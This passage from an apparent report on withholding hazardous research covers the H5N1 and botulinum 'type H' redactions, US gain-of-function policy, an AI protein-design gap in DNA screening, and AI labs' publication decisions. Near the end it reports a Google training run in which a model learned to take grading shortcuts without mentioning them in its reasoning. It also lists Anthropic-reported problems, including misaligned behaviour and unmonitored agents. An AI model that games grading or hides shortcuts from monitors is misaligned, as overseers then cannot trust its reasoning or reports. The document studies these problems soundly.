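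He called the security briefing one of the most "useless" he had ever heard, partly because it left out the risk that careless scientists would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Patterson could not discuss its contents, but wrote that many members had found it "thorough and helpful". The briefing is classified, so outsiders have only these two opinions of it.

The record supports the charge that the process was unbalanced, but not that officials planned it that way. Relman also thought it unbalanced, and said he had too little time to assess new data that no one had peer-reviewed. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge on the board, said that Osterholm's letter made valid points. Osterholm, Relman and Ehrlich had all voted against Fouchier's paper, and people who lose a vote often find fault with the process. Officials who wanted to fix the result would probably not have circulated the agenda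 in advance or let a leading opponent present evidence, and a third of the members still voted no.

The NIH influenced the outcome most by telling the board that managed access was unavailable. The obstacles to managed access were real, and the WHO's experts had identified some of them independently. But the NIH, which advised the members on which options were practical, had also funded the research, managed the board and chosen the speakers. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending the agency that funds his field, though he said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that paid for the work, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". The board was more independent than Breit's committee in 1940, whose members judged papers in their own field, but it still relied on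 an agency with a stake in the decision for much of its information.

### Was either decision a mistake?

The board's first advice rested partly on some people's mistaken belief that the viruses were deadlier to ferrets than they were. The researchers corrected this in Geneva within three months, helped by the public quarrel over the papers. If the board's advice had stayed secret, they might have had no occasion to correct it.

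The advice may have been right despite the factual error. The minority knew about the correction in March and still wanted to withhold Fouchier's paper. The first advice was also easy to reverse, and it delayed the papers by only a few months. Showing that it did more harm than good would require finding a vaccine project or surveillance laboratory that needed the missing details during those months.

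The decision to publish would look like an error of release if somebody used Fouchier's methods to cause an outbreak. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, draws on 18 publications and interviews with eight experts about research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Neither the publications nor seven of the experts identified an outbreak or illness that had definitely resulted from such research. The eighth expert was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. These findings mostly concern laboratory accidents and provide little evidence about the misuse of a published paper.

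The lack of an attack since 2012 does not prove the majority right either. If publication had created a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse each year, the chance of seeing none in 14 years would still be 0.99^14, or about 87%. Yet a risk of that size would have been a strong reason not to publish.

The benefits are also unsettled. According to several of the publications that GAO reviewed, the two papers showed that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. But the eight experts split evenly on whether research of this kind has helped produce vaccines and treatments. H5N1 has since spread to American dairy cattle, and by December 2025 it had infected 41 people exposed to commercial herds. Researchers are checking the virus for changes that might help it spread between people, which is the use the majority had in mind. Their work would support the case for full publication if it relies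 on details that a redacted paper would have left out and that they could not have obtained through managed access.

On this evidence, neither decision was clearly wrong. The NIH made a clearer mistake when it funded the experiments without asking what it would do with the results if they succeeded. If it had asked in 2006, it could have used the next five years to work out a lawful form of managed access, or decided not to pay for the work.

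### Moving the decision earlier

The government responded by moving the decision to an earlier stage. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, it released a policy requiring federal agencies to review the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The agencies had to look for seven kinds of experiment much like those on Fink's list. If an agency found one, it had to agree with the researcher on a plan to reduce the risk. It could ask for voluntary redaction, and as a last resort it could classify the research or stop paying for it. Agencies reported the results to the president's adviser on homeland security, but not to the public.

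The NIH checked 785 projects and found ten that met the definition, seven of them on influenza. By 2017 no agency had reported using a voluntary redaction under the policy. Keim objected that the policy did not require review by people without a stake in the research.

In April 2012, a new charter took away the biosecurity board's power to advise on specific experiments. The board had just shown publicly how much experts could disagree about a paper, and the change prevented it from doing so for later papers.

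In 2013 HHS adopted special rules for funding experiments that might make H5N1 spread between mammals. One condition was that researchers expected to share their results broadly, so anyone who foresaw a need to withhold the findings was not supposed to get the money. A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to set up their own committees to review dual-use projects.

Laboratory accidents in the summer of 2014 prompted the government to pause funding that autumn for experiments expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more transmissible or more harmful. Staff at one federal agency had mistakenly sent live anthrax to another laboratory, and researchers at a second agency had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. The paused experiments were a type of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger traits. The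 NIH identified 21 affected projects.

The pause ended in 2017, when HHS set up a panel to review proposals before funding them. HHS agencies such as the NIH had to refer any project that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The panel, made up of officials from different disciplines, weighed the risks and benefits in private and advised the agency, which could reject its advice. By September 2022 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all for flu research. Two were older projects that the pause had interrupted, and the panel let them continue. It would have accepted the third with extra safeguards, but the NIH funded that project only after the researchers switched to safer methods.

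GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) criticized the arrangement on two main grounds. HHS had not defined "reasonably anticipated", so funding agencies could interpret the phrase differently, and the panel saw only the projects that agencies referred. HHS also did not tell the public who reviewed the proposals, what expertise they had or how they applied the criteria. It neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations, and had not acted on them by December 2025. By then the panel had received only one more proposal, which HHS did not fund.

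The biosecurity board also thought the panel reviewed too little research. In early 2023, the board proposed extending the reviews to less transmissible or less deadly pathogens, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered its replacement. He also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and the NIH did so in June. It paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

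The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July 2026. It replaces the fixed list of pathogens with a test that can apply to any biological agent. Agencies may not fund an experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or a wider range of hosts, if the experiment could also seriously harm society. The definition of such harm includes information hazards. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments would probably be ineligible for funding.

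Borderline proposals go to a single "independent third-party review body" for the whole government. The policy addresses several of GAO's complaints by requiring the government to name the body's members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and by requiring the body to publish a report every year. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that the rules do not apply to them. But it is less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up, officials sit on it, and it only makes recommendations.

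| Arrangement | Who decides | When | Who can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu review, 2011–2012 | Authors and journals, after the board's advice | After the experiments | The public sees the advice but not the meetings |
| 2012 policy | Funding agency, with the researcher | Before and during the research | The president's homeland security adviser |
| 2014 policy | The researcher's institution and the funding agency | Before and during the research | The institution and the agency |
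| Funding pause, 2014–2017 | The government, for whole classes of experiment | Before funding, or partway through | The public knows the rule |
| 2017 panel | Funding agency, after the panel's advice | Before funding | The public sees brief summaries but not the members' names |
| 2026 policy | The government bans some work; agencies decide on the rest after the review body's advice | Before funding, with yearly checks | The public gets the members' names and an annual report |

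Scientists disagree about whether the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks it is very uncertain how the policy will work in practice and says it could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网.

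Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Researchers who fail to recognize and report a prohibited experiment can lose their federal funding for up to five years, so they have reason to avoid any work that comes close to being prohibited. If they abandon useful work, the loss will be even harder to detect than a mistake in withholding a paper, because there will be no finished paper to release later.

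The policy leaves publication decisions to researchers and journal editors and encourages them to consider stricter review. It applies mainly to federally funded work, and the government would need new legislation to stop privately funded experiments. The deadline for creating the review body was 18 October 2026, and agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place.

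## Withheld genetic sequences: a botulinum toxin and AI-designed proteins

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new botulinum toxin and let the authors, most of them at the California Department of Public Health, leave out its genetic sequence. The journal had no system for managed access. The lack of such a system had also ended the plan to redact the bird flu papers. A team that published a paper on AI-designed proteins in *Science* in 2025 also withheld sequences, but arranged for a nonprofit to handle requests for them.

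### Why the Californians were cautious

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria make, paralyses people by blocking signals from their nerves. It is the most poisonous substance known. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, antibodies that bind to the toxin. Before 2013 scientists knew of seven types of the toxin, labelled A to G, and had antitoxins against all of them.

In a sample from a baby with botulism, Stephen Arnon's team in California found bacteria that made two toxins, the familiar type B and a smaller amount of what they took to be an eighth type of botulinum toxin. Barash and Arnon named the second toxin type H and reported in *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum* that none of the standard antitoxins neutralized it in mice.

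Arnon feared that someone could use the gene sequence to make a poison that had no treatment. The fear had some basis, since several states have had or may have had botulinum weapons programmes, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use the toxin in the early 1990s, according to Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery*. The journal planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin. A California health official argued that even a partial account would help doctors diagnose and treat the disease in the meantime.

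David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's bird flu paper, thought the team was right to withhold the genetic details. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that he placed the finding in a "gray area", where full publication is risky but formal classification would hinder work on a defence. He also warned that the data would get out eventually, and that withholding results casually or often would damage science.

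Fouchier objected that the team could have waited until an antitoxin was ready and then published everything at once. He also doubted that the redacted papers had the claimed benefit, because other laboratories could not use them to recognize the new strain.

### Who approved the redaction

The journal's editors told readers that a committee from several branches of the government had reviewed the manuscripts and approved their submission. David Hooper, the deputy editor, said the journal would have been uncomfortable with the redaction without the agencies' opinions. But in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, a letter written for the Department of Health and Human Services, Korch (2014) stated that officials never received the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and did not recommend withholding the sequence.

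Arnon discussed the finding with representatives of the NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Defense Department and the FBI on 29 May 2012, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). In January 2013 George Korch, who later wrote the letter to the journal, told Arnon that the reviewers wanted the discovery published. The California department nevertheless told reporters that it had withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, and it corrected this only in April 2014. After a newspaper attributed a similar claim to Arnon in December 2013, he privately corrected it with the editors, calling the quotation "bogus".

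The editors therefore relied on an outside check that had not taken place. Nobody consulted the biosecurity board, which might have provided one. One of the journal's expert reviewers did examine the plan and advised against it. This reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately would be too dangerous, but thought the paper had little value without it and suggested waiting a year or two to publish both.

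Six biosecurity experts, including Relman, Paul Keim and Michael Osterholm from the bird flu debate, praised the journal in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013). But they asked how other scientists would get the data to confirm the work and develop antidotes, who would count as a "responsible scientist", and whether the secrecy would ever expire. They also knew of no formal review under the export rules, which had helped to defeat redaction in 2012.

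Most journal editors would have been just as unprepared. In a 2011 survey cited by Harris (2016), a security scholar who advised a National Academies committee on the subject, only 11 of 127 life-science editors had any experience with biosecurity review. Harris also pointed out that researchers, journals and funding agencies all have an interest in publication, which could lead them to play down a danger. In the type H case, redaction created a different conflict of interest, because Arnon's team could get credit for the discovery while keeping the material that competitors needed to challenge it. Nothing in the public record shows that this was Arnon's motive, but the journal had no safeguard against that conflict.

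### Who could get the strain

The CDC first asked Arnon for the bacteria in 2011. Leonard Smith, an Army researcher at the 2012 meeting, recalled that officials from every agency there seemed to want them. The agencies needed the live strain to find out whether the stockpiled antitoxins or the vaccines in development would work. That September Michael Kurilla, who ran the NIH's biodefence research office, wrote to Arnon that he had run out of ways to make progress. He warned that the toxin might be a serious weakness in defences the government had thought adequate. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

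Researchers outside the government could not get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel, of Hannover Medical School in Germany, asked for it repeatedly and said Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel argued that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients, and he doubted that the sequence alone would enable anyone to make a dangerous weapon. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was also refused. The journal's editors said they had never meant to keep the information from reputable scientists and had expected Arnon to share it.

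Arnon worried that anybody could request the sequence under California's public records law and that hackers might steal it. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. Smith, a friend of Arnon's, did not know whether these fears were justified but respected his judgement. Every laboratory that receives a dangerous microbe is another place where an accident can happen, and federal laboratories had accidents in the summer of 2014. But the agencies asking for the strain were also responsible for protecting the public against it, and a general fear of leaks was little reason to refuse them for more than two years.

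### How other laboratories corrected the claim

Johnson (2014) found weaknesses in the evidence without seeing the sequence, and described them in a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*. The bacteria produced much more type B toxin than type H, so it was extremely hard to tell which one had killed a mouse. It was also unclear whether Arnon's team had checked that their antitoxins worked. In the published experiments, a combination of antitoxins against types A, B and F had protected the mice, which suggested to Johnson that the toxin was a hybrid of types A and F. Rummel also suspected a hybrid, but neither could test the idea without the material. The California department declined to submit a reply.

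Once researchers at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin had the strain, they tested the new toxin by giving mice different combinations of antitoxins. The mice survived only if the combination included antitoxins against both A and B. The type B antitoxin neutralized the ordinary toxin, so the type A antitoxin must have neutralized the new one. Tests on nerve cells supported this conclusion.

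The gene sequence explained the result. Maslanka, Luquez and colleagues found in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H* (2016) that parts of the toxin resembled type A and other parts type F. In NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. The blade, which damages the nerve cell, resembles type F's, but antibodies mostly recognize the handle, which is very similar to type A's. A standard antitoxin in the government's stockpile already contained the antibodies needed.

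In *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, Pellett, Tepp and colleagues (2016) then purified the new toxin and confirmed that type A antibodies fully neutralized it. This removed the confusion with type B that had troubled Johnson, a co-author.

It is still unclear why the Californians got a different answer. They had used an older antitoxin developed by the Defense Department, and Susan Maslanka of the CDC guessed that it might have been weaker than the newer product, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a June 2015 news report.

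Her guess fits later evidence that the toxin is unusually hard to neutralize. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan and colleagues, 2019), which Barash and Arnon co-wrote, described the toxin as a hybrid but defended part of their original claim. The team made 21 antibodies against the part of the toxin that does not resemble type A. Only one bound to any of the seven known types, and it bound weakly to a variant of type F. Citing earlier tests, the team reported that neutralizing the new toxin takes about 500 times as much of the stockpiled antitoxin as neutralizing ordinary type A. They warned that a single vial might not be enough for some patients.

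Arnon's team was therefore wrong that existing antitoxins did not work, but right that the toxin was unusual and that a better treatment would be useful. Fan and colleagues identified a candidate, a mixture of three antibodies calculated to be at least ten times as potent against the toxin as the stockpiled antitoxin.

### What the delay cost

The CDC received the strain in January 2014, and by December its scientists had corrected the main claim, saying publicly that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. If Arnon had sent the strain when the CDC first asked, and its scientists had worked at the same speed, they could have had the answer before the end of 2012. His team did not submit their paper until May 2013, so they might never have published the mistake.

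The journal's redaction caused only part of this delay. The CDC's wait began about two years before publication, because Arnon would not share the bacteria. Anyone with the bacteria could work out the sequence, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration did so after hearing of the CDC's early results, publishing it in December 2014. But the redaction delayed people such as Johnson, who said he could have made the toxin from the gene and studied it without the original strain.

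The plan for ending the secrecy was also circular. The editors would release the sequence once an antitoxin existed, but few people could work on an antitoxin, or discover that they already had one, while the sequence and strain were secret. This is Lewis and colleagues' main criticism. They think the benefits of at least limited disclosure may have outweighed the risks, since the worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe.

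No patient is known to have died because of the delay, but for more than two years health officials could not tell whether the country had a defence against the toxin. If there had been an outbreak in that time, doctors would have had reason to doubt a treatment that would probably have helped. Attackers could also have read in the published papers about a toxin for which the country supposedly had no antidote.

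The California department defended its decision by saying that it did not usually find agents of national security importance and had chosen to proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat. In a commentary published with the correction, Keim praised the researchers for recognizing the danger themselves and the journal for warning of the toxin without publishing its sequence. But he thought other laboratories should have had the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication. The sequence could have gone to them confidentially, under the agreements that laboratories already use to transfer materials. To prevent researchers from using secrecy against competitors, he proposed that a third party without a conflict of interest hold such data, or that the restrictions expire on a set date.

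### The DNA-screening study

The 2025 study adopted much of what Keim had proposed. It examined companies that make DNA to order, many of which use software to check whether a requested sequence could produce a dangerous protein, such as a toxin, before filling the order. In October 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft finished an internal report on whether AI protein-design tools could defeat this check, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work. The tools could produce variants of known dangerous proteins that the software did not reliably recognize.

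Wittmann and Horvitz formed a confidential group to deal with the problem, and warned screening companies and the government before telling the public. Specialists from DNA suppliers and screening software makers joined them to test the software and write fixes. Much the same team described their collaboration and recommendations in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. They published the main study on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the internal report.

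The screening software missed thousands of AI-designed variants in the first tests, according to Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025). The trade publication GlobalSpec reported that the repaired software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. These results are not directly comparable, because the first is a count of all the variants missed and the second is a rate for only the variants judged most likely to keep the original protein's function.

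Type H's discoverers overestimated its danger, and nobody yet knows whether this team did the same. The variants were computer predictions, so it is unclear how the proteins would behave if someone made them. Some might be harmless, which would make the original gap less serious than it looked. Testing this directly would mean making potential toxins, which is a strong reason not to do it.

The 97% figure may also be too high. Some of the people who measured how well the repairs worked had helped to write them, and they tested only certain kinds of variant, while newer design tools may produce others. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre was glad that the team had recognized the problem early, but saw a harder one ahead, because software that now looks for known proteins of concern may have to recognize dangerous proteins that nobody has seen before. Repairs also help only if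 DNA suppliers install them.

### Managed access through IBBIS

The *Science* paper described the weakness and the results of the repair but left out the material most useful to an attacker. Researchers who need it can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Horvitz explained the system in an October 2025 essay, *When AI Meets Biology*. Applicants state who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material, including a promise not to share it.

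IBBIS divides the material into levels according to how much harm it could do. The lowest level contains summaries that carry little risk, the next contains sensitive technical data, and the highest contains the software used to produce the variants. A scientist who wants to check the team's statistics may not need the most dangerous files. The rules also allow IBBIS to lift restrictions if the risk declines, and provide for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS closes.

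Rummel and Johnson could apply only to Arnon, whose claim they wanted to check. Researchers in their position can apply to the IBBIS committee instead. The two cases differed even more in the order of events. The makers of screening software learned of the weakness before the public did, while they could still repair it. The officials responsible for the antitoxin stockpile knew about type H from the start, but could not test their defences until three months after its discoverers announced it publicly.

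The later case looks better partly because it was easier. A software company can install a fix in many places within days, but a new antitoxin takes years to develop. Microsoft also had the resources for two years of work with specialists from several companies. Many research institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose a hazardous finding, according to a RAND working paper of October 2025, which includes a procedure for scientists and funders to assess the risks.

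### What a few people still decide

Wittmann and Horvitz chose whom to warn first, and outsiders could not question that choice because they did not know about the flaw. For most of the two years before publication, a DNA supplier outside the group could have unknowingly kept using faulty software. Because the flaw could help someone make a toxin, a delay far longer than Project Zero's 90 days may have been reasonable, but it also gave others more time to rediscover the flaw and exploit it.

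The IBBIS committee decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, a question Casadevall and colleagues raised in 2013. Well-known scientists at rich universities will find it easier to prove their good intentions than a student or a small company in a country with few biosecurity specialists. A wrongful refusal would be as hard to detect as other errors of withholding. If the committee wrongly approves someone, the signed agreement gives IBBIS grounds for complaint but can't undo the disclosure. Outsiders could judge the committee better if it regularly published how many requests it received, how many it refused and why.

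IBBIS also has some ties to the discoverers. Tessa Alexanian, the study's second author, works there, and IBBIS develops screening software. It therefore has the expertise to judge requests, but also an interest in how people see the study, and it must judge even requests from applicants who suspect that the team exaggerated the danger or the success of the repair.

The same approach may soon apply to AI tools used in biology as well as to data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that helped set up IBBIS, proposed this in January 2026. A tool that predicts how easily a new virus will spread could help scientists design a vaccine, or help an attacker design a more dangerous virus. Under NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), developers would restrict each tool according to its risk, and could then oversee how people use it. A committee can't oversee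 how people use a file after handing it over, so it has to rely much more on its first judgement of the applicant.

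## What AI laboratories hold back and who may check it

NTI's framework would leave AI developers to decide who may use a dangerous biological tool. AI laboratories have been making similar decisions about their own research since at least 2018. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, keep secret some methods that competitors want, weaknesses that attackers could use, and findings that would merely embarrass the company. The same people may decide what to withhold in all three cases.

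### Two early policies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The company published a paper on the method but released only a small version of the model, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. OpenAI made the decision itself, called it an experiment, and promised to reconsider in six months. The plan resembled the redaction first proposed for the bird flu papers, which would also have released the idea and withheld the data.

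OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2: 6-Month Follow-Up* (2019). That month two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter version online, having used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, Wired reported. The full model had therefore stayed exclusive for about six months.

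Each stage of GPT-2's release gave OpenAI some evidence for deciding on the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last increase in size added little credibility. OpenAI's software could recognize the full model's text about 95% of the time, and the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

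OpenAI could not learn whether the delay had prevented any misuse. The model may have been too weak to interest propagandists, or they may have used it without anyone noticing. But OpenAI eventually released the full model, and outsiders could test the smaller versions in the meantime, so being too cautious or not cautious enough would have done fairly little harm.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studied how to keep advanced AI under control, had adopted a stricter policy in November 2018. Nate Soares, who then ran it, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Soares feared that some results might help others build powerful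 AI sooner. He also believed researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe to share.

Two years later, MIRI's Malo Bourgon reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the institute had made limited progress on these new directions and that its research leaders were looking for more promising ones. The researchers could see that their work was going slowly, but they couldn't know whether an outsider would have spotted the trouble earlier, because outsiders hadn't read the work. The secrecy may have made no difference, since the problem was very hard and MIRI's published research had not solved it either.

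Outsiders knew even less. They couldn't tell whether MIRI had withheld something dangerous or had only hidden dead ends, which other researchers might then waste years exploring. Unlike GPT-2's staged release, the policy had no schedule requiring the institute to review old decisions. But it does show that people can sincerely believe AI research is too dangerous to publish, since MIRI had no product to protect and secrecy made it harder to show donors what they were paying for.

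### Who decides what to publish

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told the Financial Times in April 2025 that they could not imagine the laboratory publishing such a paper now. The newspaper interviewed seven current and former research scientists there, who described a stricter review in which authors had to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo.

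One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might look like retaliation. DeepMind replied that it published hundreds of papers a year and was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it routinely published such papers after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

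Readers can learn little from a large total about the few results that matter most to competitors or critics, as with the US government's claim to disclose 90% of software flaws. But the account of the blocked papers came from one anonymous employee, and nobody outside the company can read the papers to judge their quality.

A dispute at OpenAI concerned research that posed no obvious danger. Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the company had become reluctant to release work on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was caught between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but also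 had to build solutions, because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI had hired a chief economist and expanded its economic research, which covered disruption as well as benefits.

If OpenAI did hold back a forecast of job losses, the information-hazard argument would hardly justify it, since the forecast is not a weapon attackers could use. A company might still reasonably want to check a frightening forecast before releasing it. Most cases are less clear. A method that makes models cheaper to train is worth money to a competitor, and anyone who shares Soares's fear will also think it dangerous to spread. Reviewers inside a company can withhold the method without deciding which of these is their reason. Like officials who classify documents, they risk more blame for disclosing something than for holding it back.

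Labs also find flaws in other people's products, including the encryption weaknesses of 2026. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* does not commit the company to strict timelines for publishing software flaws it discovers. OpenAI may publish if, for example, the maker gives permission or credible evidence shows that attackers are using the flaw. It may also tell government cybersecurity agencies without the maker's consent. This flexibility gives a maker time to finish a difficult repair, but without a deadline like Project Zero's 90 days, a slow maker feels less pressure and users may not learn for a long time that they are exposed.

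Until recently OpenAI also controlled what its outside testers could publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from the testers' contracts, which required them to submit publications to the company and get its written approval. "Confidential information" included the outputs of unreleased models and the testers' own work based on them. OpenAI said that it reviewed papers for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. It pointed to several assessments that testers had published after such a review, but these don't show whether OpenAI had refused to approve others.

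### Mistakes that companies reported themselves

Labs sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a mistake in one of its training runs. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it to look for problems. Google meant to penalize shortcuts, such as getting a good grade without doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

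With the penalty, shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned, so an engineer who looked only at the 61% drop would have wrongly thought it was working. Google used the episode to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

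Other developers might otherwise have made the same mistake and misread the result. At least one, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already made a similar mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists training problems that the company discussed in its August 2026 risk report, including exposing written reasoning to pressure from grading, training directly on misaligned behaviour, and an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

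Google's account is evidence that labs do not hide everything unflattering, but Google had little to lose by publishing it. The mistake helped to justify a policy the company already had, did not show competitors how to build a better model, and was reported alongside reassuring results about Gemini 4 Argon. The decision at DeepMind that the Financial Times described, over a paper comparing Gemini unfavourably with its rivals, would have been a harder test of openness. Google also chose which mistakes to describe, so readers cannot tell from the account how many others there were.

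### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to find out how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If models help build better models, the next generation may arrive before anyone outside the company has assessed the previous one.

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received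 a chance to try the unreleased models, but still got more access than it expected.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

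Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

R = (rise per year after October 2025) / (rise per year before it).

The main analysis gave R = 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, R ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers lowered R to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look steeper than it was.

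METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and other causes, such as hiring, for the rest. Employees reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

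Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. It let METR state its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

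Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, according to Brinsa. He conceded that the redactions would make those conclusions harder for outsiders to check, but defended withholding the details, saying they had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. Both reasons may be true, since a detailed account of which research tasks AI speeds up, and by how much, could help a competitor plan its work. For anyone who believes that AI is already advancing too quickly, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September, the competitor's gain is also a danger to everybody.

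This argument justifies keeping the evidence from rivals, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator or an auditor sworn to secrecy. Anthropic allowed some outside review by showing METR material it would not publish. But METR cannot order the company to do anything, and lawmakers who could do so have only the redacted version.

### The sentence missing from the August report

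METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

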